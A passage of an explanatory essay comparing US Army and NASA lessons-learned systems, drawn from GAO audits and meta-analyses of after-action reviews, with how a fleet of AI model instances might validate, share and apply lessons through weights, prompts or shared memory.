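# Organizational lessons-learned systems as precedents for fleet-wide AI learning

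## What a lessons-learned system does and what an AI fleet shares

A lessons-learned system is the people, procedures and records an organization uses to turn local experience into changed practice elsewhere. Armies, space agencies, airlines and large companies run such systems so that units can avoid repeating each other's mistakes. In *Dynamics of Knowledge Transfer in Organizations*, a study for the US Army, Barrett and Snider (2001) pointed out that people have always learned from experience, but formal systems for sharing it across an organization are fairly new.

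AI developers now have a version of the same task. A company can run thousands of copies, or instances, of one AI model at once, each doing a different job. These instances make up an AI fleet, as do vehicles that run the same driving software. When one instance finds a better way to do something, the developer can in principle pass it to all the others, but can pass on a mistake just as easily. Human organizations have been trying for decades to spread good lessons without the bad ones, and AI developers can compare their own efforts with that record.

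### Five steps, and one repair tip

A lessons-learned system works in five steps: capture, validation, distribution, application, and verification that behaviour changed. An invented example shows what each involves. A company maintains lifts in several cities. A mechanic in a seaside town gets a call about a lift that stops between floors and shows a particular fault code. She unplugs the connector on the door sensor, dries it, and plugs it back in, and the lift runs.

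Capture means that she writes this down. The company then has an observation, a report of what happened in one place that nobody has yet analysed or checked. But if she is late for her next call she may write nothing, and if she writes only "reseated connector, fixed", nobody will later know what sort of lift or building it was. Armies have a routine for this step, the after-action review, in which participants compare what they planned with what happened.

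Validation is a check by someone other than the author that the lesson is correct and useful. Barrett and Snider list the questions this step raises, which are whether the information needs verification, whether it describes the circumstances well enough for others to judge if it applies to them, and whether it fits the organization's policies. An engineer at the lift company tries the fix on ten other lifts with the same code. It works in damp shafts near the sea, but inland the usual cause turns out to be a worn cable, and moving the connector only hides the fault for a few days. So he adds a scope condition, a statement of the circumstances in which the lesson applies. The revised tip is to dry the connector if the shaft is damp and otherwise to inspect the cable. If the company had sent out the mechanic's original tip, it would have spread a lesson that holds only in damp shafts.

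Even a carefully tested lesson needs a scope condition. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, an article on decision-making in organizations, makes this point about randomized controlled trials, which assign a treatment by chance to isolate its effect. A trial can establish whether the treatment worked for its participants without showing whether it would work for anyone else. With ten lifts on the coast, the engineer would have had a clear result but still drawn the wrong rule from it.

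Distribution gets the lesson to the other mechanics. The company can send it to them, for instance as an alert on their tablets, or leave it in a database for them to find. Application happens when a mechanic in another coastal town meets the fault and follows the lesson. Verification means checking whether mechanics now dry the connector in damp shafts and whether repeat calls for this fault have fallen. That requires call-out records from before and after the change.

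Many descriptions of lessons-learned systems stop well before that. In the general sequence that Barrett and Snider take from earlier work, someone generates a lesson and submits it for processing, and the system makes it available to others. The sequence doesn't require anyone to use it. Definitions of "lesson learned" also vary. The US Army's, as they quote it, reserves the term for "validated knowledge and experience", while the Marine Corps' covers procedures for working around shortfalls in equipment, training and the like. The mechanic's tip would have met the Marine Corps definition on the day she wrote it, but the Army's only after the engineer had been to see the other lifts.

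### Lesson identified, lesson learned

An organization has identified a lesson when someone has written it down, but has learned it only when behaviour has changed. The lift company identifies its lesson when the engineer approves the text, but does not learn it if no mechanic ever opens the database.

People in armed forces often complain about the gap between collecting lessons and applying them. A December 2025 post from the University of Greenwich summarizes research based on 71 interviews and comparisons between Estonia, the Netherlands and Ukraine. The researchers found that soldiers learn mostly through informal channels, which are fragile, and that the formal processes lack visibility and trust. They think the main difficulty is applying lessons, more than the procedures for collecting them. The post doesn't break down the interviews, so it supports the pattern but provides little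 evidence of its size.

Barrett and Snider name a common planning error, "If you build it, they will come," which is the belief that members of an organization will use a system because it exists. But members may have no time to write lessons up, or may not want to admit that something went wrong. Someone who faces a new problem may think it unique and never search for an old answer. These reasons for not using a system are matters of motive and culture, and better software does little about them. They also look least likely to carry over to AI instances, which have no career to protect.

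### Small samples and superstitious learning

A lesson can spread smoothly through an organization and still be false. One cause is that the people who draw lessons usually have very few cases to draw them from. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) described two ways organizations try to learn from rare events. An organization can experience the event more richly, or it can simulate experience it never had. March and colleagues did not claim that either is sure to produce valid knowledge.

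The other cause is superstitious learning. According to the review *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), it occurs when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions affected the outcome. The risk is greatest where results hardly depend on what anyone does. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine will fail, so an organization reinforces whatever it happened to be doing, and early, fairly arbitrary choices become standard practice. In very bad times, nothing works, so the organization keeps changing its routines in search of one that does.

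Suppose each of 10,000 instances in an AI fleet tries a useless procedure three times on a task that succeeds 80% of the time with or without it. The chance that all three of an instance's attempts succeed is 0.8³, or 0.512, so about 5,120 instances would see the procedure succeed every time and would have grounds to record it as a success. Even if the procedure did harm, lowering the success rate to 70%, about 3,430 instances would still have a perfect record, since 0.7³ is 0.343.

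Three successes are weak evidence even when the procedure is good. If it raised the success rate to 95%, an instance would succeed three times out of three with probability 0.857, only about 1.7 times the probability with the useless procedure. Longer runs are stronger evidence, but it takes 14 successes in a row before the chance of getting the run by luck alone falls below 5%. Even then, about 440 instances in a fleet of 10,000 would get such a run by luck.

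The fleet as a whole has much more evidence than any single instance. About 24,000 of its 30,000 attempts succeeded, or 80%. Anyone who counted every attempt and knew how often the task succeeds without the procedure would see that the procedure does nothing. But if instances record only their successes, or nobody knows the success rate without the procedure, the fleet accumulates about 5,000 notes whose agreement looks like proof that the procedure works.

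Levitt and March saw a related problem among human organizations. Sharing gives each organization more experience to draw on, but if the shared experiences are not independent, organizations tend to overestimate how much experience supports a lesson. Some of what each learns from the others may be an echo of what it already believed. Instances of one model seem especially prone to this problem because they share the same training and are likely to misread a result in the same way. The 5,120 figure assumes that the attempts are at least independent.

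*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* offers some evidence that superstitious learning costs businesses money. It examined US bank mergers and found that the higher managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse their next merger performed. Mergers are rare and their results are hard to judge, so managers could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The finding is a correlation, and overconfidence could produce it even if managers had learned no false lesson about how to run a merger.

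A lucky success may also be harder to unlearn than an unlucky failure. This is still a prediction, and *Learning in a noisy world* sets out a plan to test it on 800 people. It would make sense, because people have a reason to re-examine a good method that has failed once but no such reason to re-examine a useless one that has just worked.

Levitt and March warned that organizations that make frequent small changes alter the situation before they have understood it, so they tend to drift at random instead of improving. They thought somewhat slow and imprecise learning often has an advantage. An AI fleet that updated its practice every hour would do the opposite of what they advised.

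### Three places to keep experience

An AI fleet can keep what it has learned in the model's weights, in the text given to the model, or in notes outside the model.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. If the lift company used an AI model to advise its mechanics, a developer could train the model further on repair records, and every instance that loaded the new weights would tend to give the new advice without looking anything up. But the lesson would be spread across a very large number of values, so nobody could read it as a sentence or easily delete it on its own. The surest way to undo it would be a rollback, which returns the whole fleet to an earlier version.

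The text given to the model consists of the instructions, documents and conversation so far that an instance has available as it works. The company could add the connector tip to the instructions today, and people can read it there and remove it later. The tip affects only the instances that receive it. Whatever an instance works out during a job is lost at the end unless someone or something saves it.

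A shared memory store fills that gap. It is a set of written notes outside the model that several instances can read and some can change, and developers already sell such products. It is the closest equivalent to a human lessons database and has the same weakness, since an instance has to find the right note at the right moment and then act on it.

Where a fleet stores its lessons changes which of the five steps are hard. If the lessons are stored in weights, distributing and applying them is nearly one step, but a reviewer has little to read. If they are stored in notes, a reviewer can check every entry before it spreads, but it is again uncertain whether the lessons will be applied.

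### The case that copies escape the human problem

The strongest claim for sharing knowledge through weights comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract for a talk at MIT, compares two ways of storing knowledge. Knowledge that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware, as in a brain, dies with the hardware. Its owner can pass it on only by having a learner imitate the owner's outputs, which Hinton called "a slow and painful process". Digital models do not have this limit, because thousands of identical copies can study different datasets and share what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights.

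The averaging works as follows. All *n* copies start from the same weights, *w*. Each copy studies its own data and computes the change that would fit those data best: *d*₁ for the first copy, *d*₂ for the second, and so on. Every copy then moves to the same new weights:

*w* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

After identical copies of a model share what they learned, each copy carries something of what all of them saw. The copies remain identical, so they can share again. In an interview excerpt reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. He gives this sharing as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

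Hinton is describing how models learn from datasets, and he does not say that instances working for customers pool their experience in the same way. Averaging would help with the small samples in the example above, because an instance that saw the useless procedure fail would also affect the weights. It would not help if the data contained only successes, and it would not remove an error that every copy makes.

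The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to whole companies. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical firm in which AI systems do all the work, including the management. Patel assumes future systems that can do basically anything a human can, and he is 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. A large model at the centre of the firm, which he calls "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. Mega-Sundar might learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, whereas a human chief executive has to rely on filtered reports.

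Patel expects the central model to do better than plain averaging. It could take in explicit summaries, edit specific insights directly into its weights, or exchange latent representations (the numerical states inside a network) without first turning them into words. He concludes that the firm would have almost no miscommunication and would preserve and share all the know-how of millions of copies. He also thinks the problem of motive would go away inside the firm, since copies of one model would not pursue their own goals against the company's.

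If Patel is right, most of the problems Barrett and Snider worried about disappear, because nobody is too busy or embarrassed to report a lesson and nobody neglects to look for one. Lessons would still need to be validated. Patel writes that the firm would give all this knowledge "due consideration", and the check would have to happen at that stage, but he does not say how it would work. Perfect copying would preserve the whole connector tip, including the mistaken idea that it works inland.

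In a note to the essay, Patel also suggests that AI systems may do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols after all, because the narrow channel forces them to compress what they know into insight. He accepts the essayist Gwern Branwen's argument that planning inside a firm needs a slower, unbiased measure of success from outside it, which in a market economy is profit and loss. Without one, the firm's internal judgments can drift away from reality. He expects outside shareholders to know about as little of what happens inside the firm as they do now, so profit and loss would be the main check. But a lift company with ten thousand tips in circulation could not use its annual accounts to find the bad one.

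## The US Army: after-action reviews and a central lessons office

The US Army learns from experience in two ways. A unit holds an after-action review to learn from what it has just done, and a central office gathers lessons from many units and passes them to the rest of the Army. Good evidence shows that the reviews help the people who take part in them. The central office has a weaker record. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditors kept finding units repeating mistakes the Army had already written up.

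### A review after a mock battle

Army units practise large battles at combat training centres, such as the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. A visiting unit fights an opposing force that manoeuvres freely, and lasers replace live rounds. Electronic instruments record the unit's actions and observers from the centre evaluate them, according to *Army Training* (1993), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

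After the battle, the unit meets to review it. An observer who watched the unit but did not command it usually leads the discussion. The leader asks what the unit planned to do, what happened, why it happened that way, and what the unit should keep and change next time. The soldiers are supposed to find most of the answers themselves.

The recordings matter most for the second question. Suppose a company commander remembers that his tanks reached a ridge on time and met the enemy there by chance. The recorded positions show that the tanks arrived twelve minutes late, and on the radio tape a scout reports the enemy's approach over a channel the commander wasn't listening to. The group can then discuss why the report never reached him instead of arguing about luck.

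Researchers generally count a discussion as an after-action review only if participants examine a specific event, use more than one source of information, and aim to improve, with no grade or promotion at stake. Removing those stakes addresses the reluctance to admit mistakes that Barrett and Snider described.

### How much a review helps

Keiser and Arthur (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, pooled the results of 61 studies, which covered 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. They found an average benefit of *d* = 0.79. This statistic expresses the benefit in units of the ordinary spread of scores:

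*d* = (average score with reviews − average score without reviews) / standard deviation of the scores

If teams without reviews average 60 points on an exercise, with a standard deviation of 10, a *d* of 0.79 means teams with reviews average about 68. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team with reviews scores higher than about 79% of teams without them.

Keiser and Arthur combined several kinds of training outcome. An earlier meta-analysis covered only performance, which the underlying studies measured in ways such as simulator scores, hospital records and experts' ratings. It found a *d* of 0.67 across 46 samples and described this as an improvement of about 25%. That figure matches a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile on a bell curve, and doesn't mean that a team gets 25% more done or makes 25% fewer errors.

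The true benefit may be somewhat smaller. Three of the 46 samples had very large effects, and without them the average effect falls to 0.54. Studies that relied on ratings found an average effect of 1.07, compared with 0.58 for studies that used objective measures. Many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random. Forty of the samples came from simulated tasks, and the six from real work averaged 0.56. Even the lower figures are impressive for sessions that took about 18 minutes.

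The evidence on how to run a review is less consistent. In the earlier analysis, reviews with a facilitator did about three times as well as reviews without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur, who analyzed more studies, found the best results when teams led their own reviews of their work as a team, or when participants led the review with objective recordings to look at. A tight structure helped in the military but made little difference in healthcare. Objective recordings helped consistently. But Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, which covers 91 studies, found that in most settings technology has a narrow role in reviews, such as helping to run the exercise.

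All these figures compare the performance of people who took part in a review with their own earlier performance or with that of people who had no review. The studies don't test whether a second unit does better because the first one reviewed its battle, and the earlier meta-analysis left it to future research whether people carry the benefit into their next team. So a unit can learn a great deal at Fort Irwin while the next unit to arrive makes the same mistake.

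### From one unit to the whole Army

The Army founded the Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 1985 to carry lessons between units. GAO's *Military Training* (1995), an audit covering all the armed services, dates the start of the Army's lessons programme to 1986. At the time of the audit, the Center had about 25 civilian and military analysts, while the Marine Corps' programme had four full-time staff.

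In the 1980s, combat units preparing defensive positions at the training centres were delayed waiting for construction materials, and their soldiers were weak in basic fortification. The Center's analysts gathered evidence of such problems from after-action reports, recordings and observers' evaluations. They looked for problems that recurred across units and published their findings in bulletins and newsletters.

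Those went to organizations throughout the Army, including 18 schools run by its Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC). Each school covered one specialty, such as infantry, armour or engineering. A school could change its courses or revise doctrine, the Army's official guidance on how its forces should operate, and it was also supposed to validate the solution. In theory, soldiers who took the new course would be better prepared for the next exercise. A regulation required TRADOC to track what became of each problem, and TRADOC gave that job to the Combined Arms Command, the headquarters above the Center.

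The Combined Arms Command issued a corrective plan for the construction problem in 1988. Four years later, the training centres were still reporting similar deficiencies. Officials told GAO that the tasks were complex and that units had too many other demands on their training time at home. GAO thought poor monitoring of the plan might also have contributed. Officials at the Engineer School knew little about what anyone had done to carry it out and needed several days to find a copy.

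The Army still follows roughly the same route. The Center for Army Lessons Learned now uses a web-based repository, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, and takes emerging issues to an Army Lessons Learned Forum, which looks for changes to make in doctrine, training, equipment and other areas. MeriTalk's *T2COM Chief* reports that the Combined Arms Command still turns lessons into doctrine and training. It now does so under the Transformation and Training Command, which replaced TRADOC.

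### The same mistakes in unit after unit

GAO's 1993 audit found that the construction problem was typical. In September 1992 the Center had listed problems that kept recurring at the training centres. Units tracked the battle poorly, coordinated their reconnaissance poorly, planned artillery and other fire support that didn't fit their troops' movements, and performed badly under chemical threat. The Center had been finding problems in these areas for many years.

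GAO blamed two missing steps, the first of which was setting priorities. The Center published its findings without ranking them, so each school chose what to work on without knowing which problems TRADOC's leaders thought most serious. TRADOC had tried to fix this in 1988, when senior officers ranked 28 problems by importance. Its commander approved the list that April, but nobody put it into effect. TRADOC could not tell the auditors why, because everyone involved had left and no records remained.

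The other missing step was tracking. TRADOC knew what the Center had sent out, but neither it nor the schools that GAO visited recorded which lessons had changed a course or a manual. They also had no way to learn whether a change had worked.

A deputy commander at the Combined Arms Command defended the Army's approach, telling GAO that school staff knew about the problems and took appropriate steps. The staff telephoned observers at the training centres, and many had been observers themselves. This is a reasonable account of how experienced people learn, and it agrees with the University of Greenwich's finding that soldiers rely mostly on informal channels. But the Army moves its officers to new posts every few years and they take what they know with them, which is how the 1988 list disappeared.

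TRADOC officials also argued that some mistakes will always recur, because the Army keeps training new soldiers and some tasks are hard. They thought the deficiencies had become less severe. GAO conceded that they might be right. Its evidence can't settle the point, because it lists recurring problems without giving rates. If 60% of units had mishandled reconnaissance in 1988 and 30% in 1992, the problem would have been listed both times. The argument about new soldiers would be weaker for an AI developer that stored its lessons in a model's weights, since every new instance would start with them.

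### Friendly fire before and after the Gulf War

The most serious case in the 1993 audit concerned friendly fire. In August 1988, an M1 tank on a firing range in Germany fired several rounds outside its area, hitting two infantry vehicles and causing several casualties. TRADOC's commander told the Center to study the problem, and the Center found that units at Fort Irwin were "destroying" their own side's vehicles with their lasers.

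In February 1989 the Combined Arms Command issued a plan to correct deficiencies in six areas: assessing risk, navigating on land, assessing and identifying targets, and planning and controlling fire. The plan assigned specific actions to specific organizations. According to GAO, those organizations either did not carry out the actions or kept no record of doing so, and the Center kept finding the same kind of problem at Fort Irwin during 1990.

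Then the Army began preparing for war with Iraq. In December 1990 the Combined Arms Command issued a second plan, which covered the same six areas and two more. The Army carried this one out more aggressively, and the training data improved. Officials at the Center told GAO that it had taken the Gulf War to get the Army to act. There was apparently little wrong with the original lesson, since the new plan kept all six areas, but the Army now had an urgent reason to make sure people followed it.

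GAO reported that by 1995 friendly-fire incidents at Fort Irwin had fallen by more than half. This is the best sign in either audit that a lesson changed what units did, but it is unclear how much of the fall came from the lessons programme. GAO measures the fall from the start of the Army's corrective plan in one place and from 1990 in another. It also says the plan drew on an analysis of incidents from 1990 to 1993, so part of the fall may have come before the plan. A war in which friendly fire was a major worry would also have made crews more careful without the Center's help.

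The Army could see the improvement only because it had a count of the incidents at a training centre over several years. The two audits give no comparable figures for the other problems.

### How the other services compared

GAO's 1995 audit compared the four services and the Joint Staff, which works on military matters that involve more than one service. Despite its troubles, the Army was the best of them at finding recurring problems. The audit's findings on the Army came mainly from the work for the 1993 report.

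| | Collecting lessons | Looking for trends | Testing whether a fix worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Used reports and independent observers | Yes | No formal test; a new process was due in September 1995 |
| Marine Corps | Received about half of the required reports | No | Required |
| Navy | Left out reports of after-action debriefings | No | Not required |
| Air Force | Varied by command | No | Required, but only two of four commands contacted had a procedure |
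| Joint Staff | Checked reports against the exercise schedule | No | Left to regional commanders, who seldom tested |

The Department of Defense disputed part of this, saying that the Marine Corps did analyse its lessons when it chose problems to correct, and that the Air Force didn't need to study trends because it dealt with deficiencies as they came up. GAO replied that the Marine Corps looked only at the individual problems it had selected, which could hide recurring ones, and that the Air Force's claim was not true of lessons kept by its major commands.

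The Navy lacked trend analysis because it left out any new lesson that resembled one already in its database. This kept the database smaller, but a problem reported fifty times looked the same as a problem reported once. A shared memory store for AI instances would lose the same information if it merged similar notes without keeping a count of them.

Some databases had few readers. One Air Force command's database held more than 4,000 lessons but received only about one request a week from the command's units in 1994. One of the units GAO visited didn't know the database existed. Marines told GAO they had no training in how to search their database, which came on CD-ROM. Some officers on the Navy's Atlantic Fleet staff felt no need for the database and preferred newsletters, messages and talking to colleagues on other ships.

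According to an Air Force report on the US operation in Somalia in the early 1990s, almost every problem that came up there had already been documented in earlier exercises and operations. "We end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results," the report concluded. Joint Staff officials said a lack of training on the system for planning air and sea transport had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s.

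Both audits are now more than thirty years old, and in both cases the Department of Defense broadly agreed to make improvements. But the Army later moved in the opposite direction on one point, when a 2018 directive freed brigades, which typically have several thousand soldiers, and all smaller units from having to take part in the lessons programme. Most soldiers fight and train in these units, so the Army now depends more on volunteers, observers and analysts to capture what the units learn. The change may have done less harm than it seems to, since the Marine Corps received only about half the reports it required.

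### Putting the lesson in front of the planner

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory thought people shouldn't have to search for lessons, although better search training might have helped the marines with their CD-ROM. In *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap* (2001), Aha, Weber and colleagues argued that lessons systems fail because they don't bring a lesson to someone's attention when and where it applies. Their remedy was to build the lessons into the software people use for planning.

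They tried this with a tool for planning military operations such as evacuating civilians from a dangerous country. A planner using such a tool breaks a broad task into smaller and smaller ones until they are specific enough to assign. The researchers stored each lesson in a form the software could match against the plan. Each entry held the task the lesson applied to, the conditions under which it was useful, a suggested action, and the experience behind it.

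The lift company's repair tip from earlier would fit this form. The task would be "clear the door fault", the condition would be "the shaft is damp", and the suggestion would be "dry the connector". A mechanic planning a repair inland would never see it. In an ordinary database, readers may skip the sentence that states the scope condition, but here the condition determines whether the lesson appears.

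As the planner worked, the software compared the current task and the state of the plan with the stored lessons. When both matched, the lesson appeared on the screen, and the planner could change the plan to follow it. The planner didn't have to suspect that a lesson existed or think of search terms, which addresses Barrett and Snider's worry about people who believe their problem is unique.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated military setting by comparing plans made with and without the lessons. They scored the plans on measures such as evacuation time and number of casualties. The plans that used the lessons did significantly better.

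This is encouraging, but the experiment tested the delivery of lessons far more than the lessons themselves. A lesson can improve a simulated evacuation only if the simulation includes the effect that the lesson describes. If the designers wrongly believed that a procedure saved time, it would still save time in the simulation. The experiment also could not show whether staff officers in a real headquarters would follow good prompts or start dismissing all prompts after several irrelevant ones.

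The method also has drawbacks. Someone has to write out the conditions for every lesson precisely enough for software to check them, which is slow and requires knowing the conditions in the first place. If the conditions are too narrow, people who could use the lesson won't see it, and if they are too broad, it will go to people it will mislead. A wrong lesson would also reach planners just when they were most likely to act on it.

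### Quick-Fire and VICTOR

The Army's newer tools divide the work differently, with Quick-Fire handling the early steps. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024) describes Quick-Fire as a system that tracks observations made during exercises, experiments and operations, from the time the Center receives them until the Army organizations responsible for each field deliver finished lessons. The Center moved its data from SharePoint, a document-sharing system, to Army Vantage, the Army's data platform, where a dashboard combines the observations with doctrine and the Center's past publications. *CALL Insider newsletter, 1st QTR, FY26* (Center for Army Lessons Learned, 2026) still covers Quick-Fire.

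A system of this kind could supply part of the tracking that GAO found missing in 1993, since an observation recorded in a shared process is harder to lose than one printed in a newsletter. But a lesson that has completed the process has only been identified, not yet learned. To close the gap, the Army would also have to track whether the lesson changed the course or manual it was meant to change, and then whether units applied it in the next exercise.

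The Army's AI platform VICTOR is meant to get knowledge to soldiers. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) presents it as an answer to a familiar complaint, that lessons sit in disconnected systems where soldiers have trouble finding them. A soldier asks a question on a phone and gets one written answer instead of a list of links. VICTOR leaves the existing databases in place and connects them. It could reach more than 1,500 of them by September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Army Eyes Pre-Christmas Launch for ‘Victor’ AI Tool* (2026).

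Soldiers can also contribute through a forum, where they post questions and observations and others reply from experience in the field, according to IBTimes UK, which draws on an interview in WIRED. A chatbot uses the posts to generate answers and cites the relevant discussions so readers can trace the advice to its source.

Adding lessons to VICTOR is much easier than adding them to the Naval Research Laboratory's software, because nobody has to encode each one by hand. The disadvantage is that VICTOR seems to rely mainly on soldiers to ask it questions. The Army says it will bring relevant material directly to users, but the examples it gives are questions, such as how to carry out maintenance checks on a vehicle or how to plan radio frequency use in an exercise. A planner who doesn't realize he has a problem won't ask about it, whereas the Laboratory's software could interrupt him. VICTOR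 does remove much of the effort of searching, which the marines and naval officers complained about in the 1990s.

VICTOR also mixes doctrine, which has been through the Army's schools, with forum posts, each of which is one soldier's observation. The citations guard against invented answers by letting a reader check that somebody really said it, but they don't show that the advice is correct or that it works outside the place where the soldier tried it. When software condenses ten discussions into a paragraph, it most easily loses the sort of detail that the lift engineer added, such as whether the shaft was damp. A reader could recover that detail by opening the sources, but VICTOR is meant to save soldiers from having to do that.

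Doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth are also using generative AI to work faster, according to *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026). This could shorten the wait between a finding and a new manual. But in the cases GAO studied, the Army often had the right text years before anyone acted on it, so faster writing would not have helped much.

The Army gave VICTOR to a first group of soldiers and civilian staff in August 2026 and aimed to release it to the whole force that autumn. On September 10 Lieutenant General James Isenhower, who leads the command responsible for it, said he would like to launch it before Christmas but was in no hurry. MeriTalk reports that he wanted it launched only once it could reach enough databases to give quick and authoritative answers and soldiers could use it easily on their own phones. The Army appears not to have released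 VICTOR more widely by early October, and it has published no measurements of VICTOR's effect on what units do.

Isenhower's conditions concern whether the tool works and whether soldiers can access it, but they don't require evidence that units with VICTOR stop repeating old mistakes. The Army is well placed to collect that evidence because its training centres already record how units perform. It could give VICTOR to some units before others and compare how often each group makes mistakes such as mishandling reconnaissance or hitting its own vehicles.

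## NASA: a lessons database that managers rarely used

Since the early 1990s, NASA, the US space agency, has shared lessons between its ten centres mainly through a database called the Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS). Auditors found in 2001, and again a decade later, that most project managers ignored it or got little from it. NASA also had the opposite problem in 2013, when a team too readily accepted a wrong explanation for water in an astronaut's helmet, and the same fault nearly drowned him a week later.

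### How a lesson gets into the database

NASA started its lessons-learned system on paper in 1992 and put it online in 1994, according to an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). GAO's *NASA* (2002) dates the database to 1995. By 2002 the database held more than 900 lessons, on subjects from programme management to the causes of technical failures.

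Any individual, project or supporting organization at NASA can submit a lesson. Under NASA's 2005 procedure, the submission goes to a Lessons Learned Committee at the centre, which can also look for lessons itself. The committee validates the lesson, with help from a subject expert if necessary, and adds a recommendation. The centre then makes sure that publishing the lesson wouldn't break export rules or raise patent or legal problems. A manager at headquarters reviews the text, and a curator uploads it. The committee should also add the lesson to the centre's documents and training.

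According to GAO, NASA requires a lesson to be significant, valid and applicable. A significant lesson has a real or assumed effect on operations, a valid one is factually correct, and an applicable one identifies a specific design, process or decision that makes failures less likely or reinforces a good result.

These are sensible tests, but the lift mechanic's original repair tip could have passed all of them. It affected operations, was a true account of what got her lift running, and named a specific action. None of the tests requires a scope condition. A lesson can pass even the "applicable" test by naming a specific action, without saying where else that action works.

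NASA also did not review lessons after publishing them. When GAO looked at the database, entries stayed there indefinitely, even if they were no longer relevant. Staff counted how often people opened and searched the database, but not how often projects applied its lessons.

### What managers told GAO

Congress asked GAO to investigate after NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One of them, the $113 million Mars Polar Lander, was designed without the means to send data during its descent, even though NASA had already identified the importance of such data after the 1992 Mars Observer mission failed. Investigators of the Lander's loss concluded that it had probably shut off its engines too early, after false signals from its legs indicated that it had landed. They could not be certain, presumably in part because they had no data from the descent.

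In June and July 2001 GAO sent a questionnaire to all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers, and 115 of them (60%) completed it. The first results appeared in GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), and the 2002 report analysed the same survey further. Of the managers who answered:

- 27% had not known about the database before the survey
- 23% had submitted a lesson to it in the previous two years
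- 17.5% had applied a lesson they found in it
- 58% said NASA's systems did not let them find the right lesson at the right time
- 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time.

Lack of awareness was only part of the problem. About 45% of managers reported searching for lessons at least once in the previous two years, many more than had ever applied what they found. One official told GAO that it took about two weeks to go through the database, which works out to roughly 90 lessons per working day. Another manager complained of having to weed out irrelevant entries to find a few "jewels".

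Managers also had reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes. One told GAO, "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up." Others said they had no time to agree on what the lesson was and describe it in a way that would help another project.

Most managers said they learned lessons mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues. Low use of the database therefore doesn't prove that people learned nothing, and these other sources probably work well within a project. But managers knew much less about lessons from other centres than about those from their own. GAO also pointed out that lessons passed on in conversation may not be validated.

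NASA broadly agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included a better search function, rewards for sharing and a way to send important lessons to the people who needed them. It had already spent about $135,000 designing a new version of the database before abandoning the project. The safety office, which ran the database, thought the specification was inadequate and had no money to build the prototype. In October 2002, NASA added an entry about the database itself, *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database* (2002).

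### The same complaints ten years later

For the 2012 audit, the Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 space projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database and 12 had contributed to it. Of the 16 users, six called it useful and ten said it had not helped their projects.

These shares are higher than GAO's, but they don't show improvement, because GAO had surveyed all of NASA's programme and project managers and asked about contributions over two years, while the Inspector General surveyed only managers of recent space missions and asked about whole projects.

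Meanwhile, NASA had relaxed its rules. In its 2002 and 2005 policies, it told managers to contribute lessons during a project, for instance at major milestones. From 2007, they had to contribute them only when the project closed. That can be many years after the early design decisions, and the manager who made them may have left by then. In 2009 the Chief Engineer, who was responsible for the system, wrote to the centres urging teams to hold a workshop as soon as they finished a major piece of work. He later acknowledged that the letter had produced no measurable improvement.

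Some managers had good reasons for not using the database. One ran a series of satellites and applied the lessons from each to the next, which is what a lessons-learned system is meant to achieve. Others published their findings in technical reports or presented them at NASA's project management conference. Several said their projects were unique, or that the entries came from projects very different from their own. A manager building a one-of-a-kind instrument may be right about that, although Barrett and Snider had warned that people often believe their problem is unique.

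Other managers found the database outdated and hard to use. One said the team had found nothing useful but could at least say it had "checked this box". Managers can comply with a rule to search the database without learning anything from it.

One manager said that projects get no money for recording lessons and are usually short of time and money already. Once a mission launches, NASA quickly moves its staff to other work. *The Value of Identifying and Recovering Lost GN&C Lessons Learned*, a paper on guidance, navigation and control, reports that, as a result, team members may know a lesson well but never write it down, or record it so poorly that engineers elsewhere never notice it. The paper recommends "Pause and Learn", a quick way for teams to capture lessons, similar in purpose to the Army's after-action review.

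The Inspector General questioned whether the roughly $750,000 a year that NASA spent on the system was a prudent investment. The Chief Engineer replied that it was. He conceded that the benefits of sharing lessons are hard to quantify but pointed to monthly usage figures for the database. He also agreed to appoint a Chief Knowledge Officer, who would write a strategy for sharing knowledge across NASA. The Inspector General remained sceptical, with good reason, since usage figures don't measure whether the database changes how anyone builds a spacecraft.

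A better argument for keeping the database is that it can preserve knowledge after a project ends. In an interview that NASA published, an official named Bell explained that the money for maintaining a project's knowledge runs out when the project ends. The database had preserved about 112 lessons from the end of the Space Shuttle programme. An organization may need such an archive even if few people consult it in a given year, though someone still has to find the right entry when it is needed.

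### Thirty-five lessons from one centre, five from another

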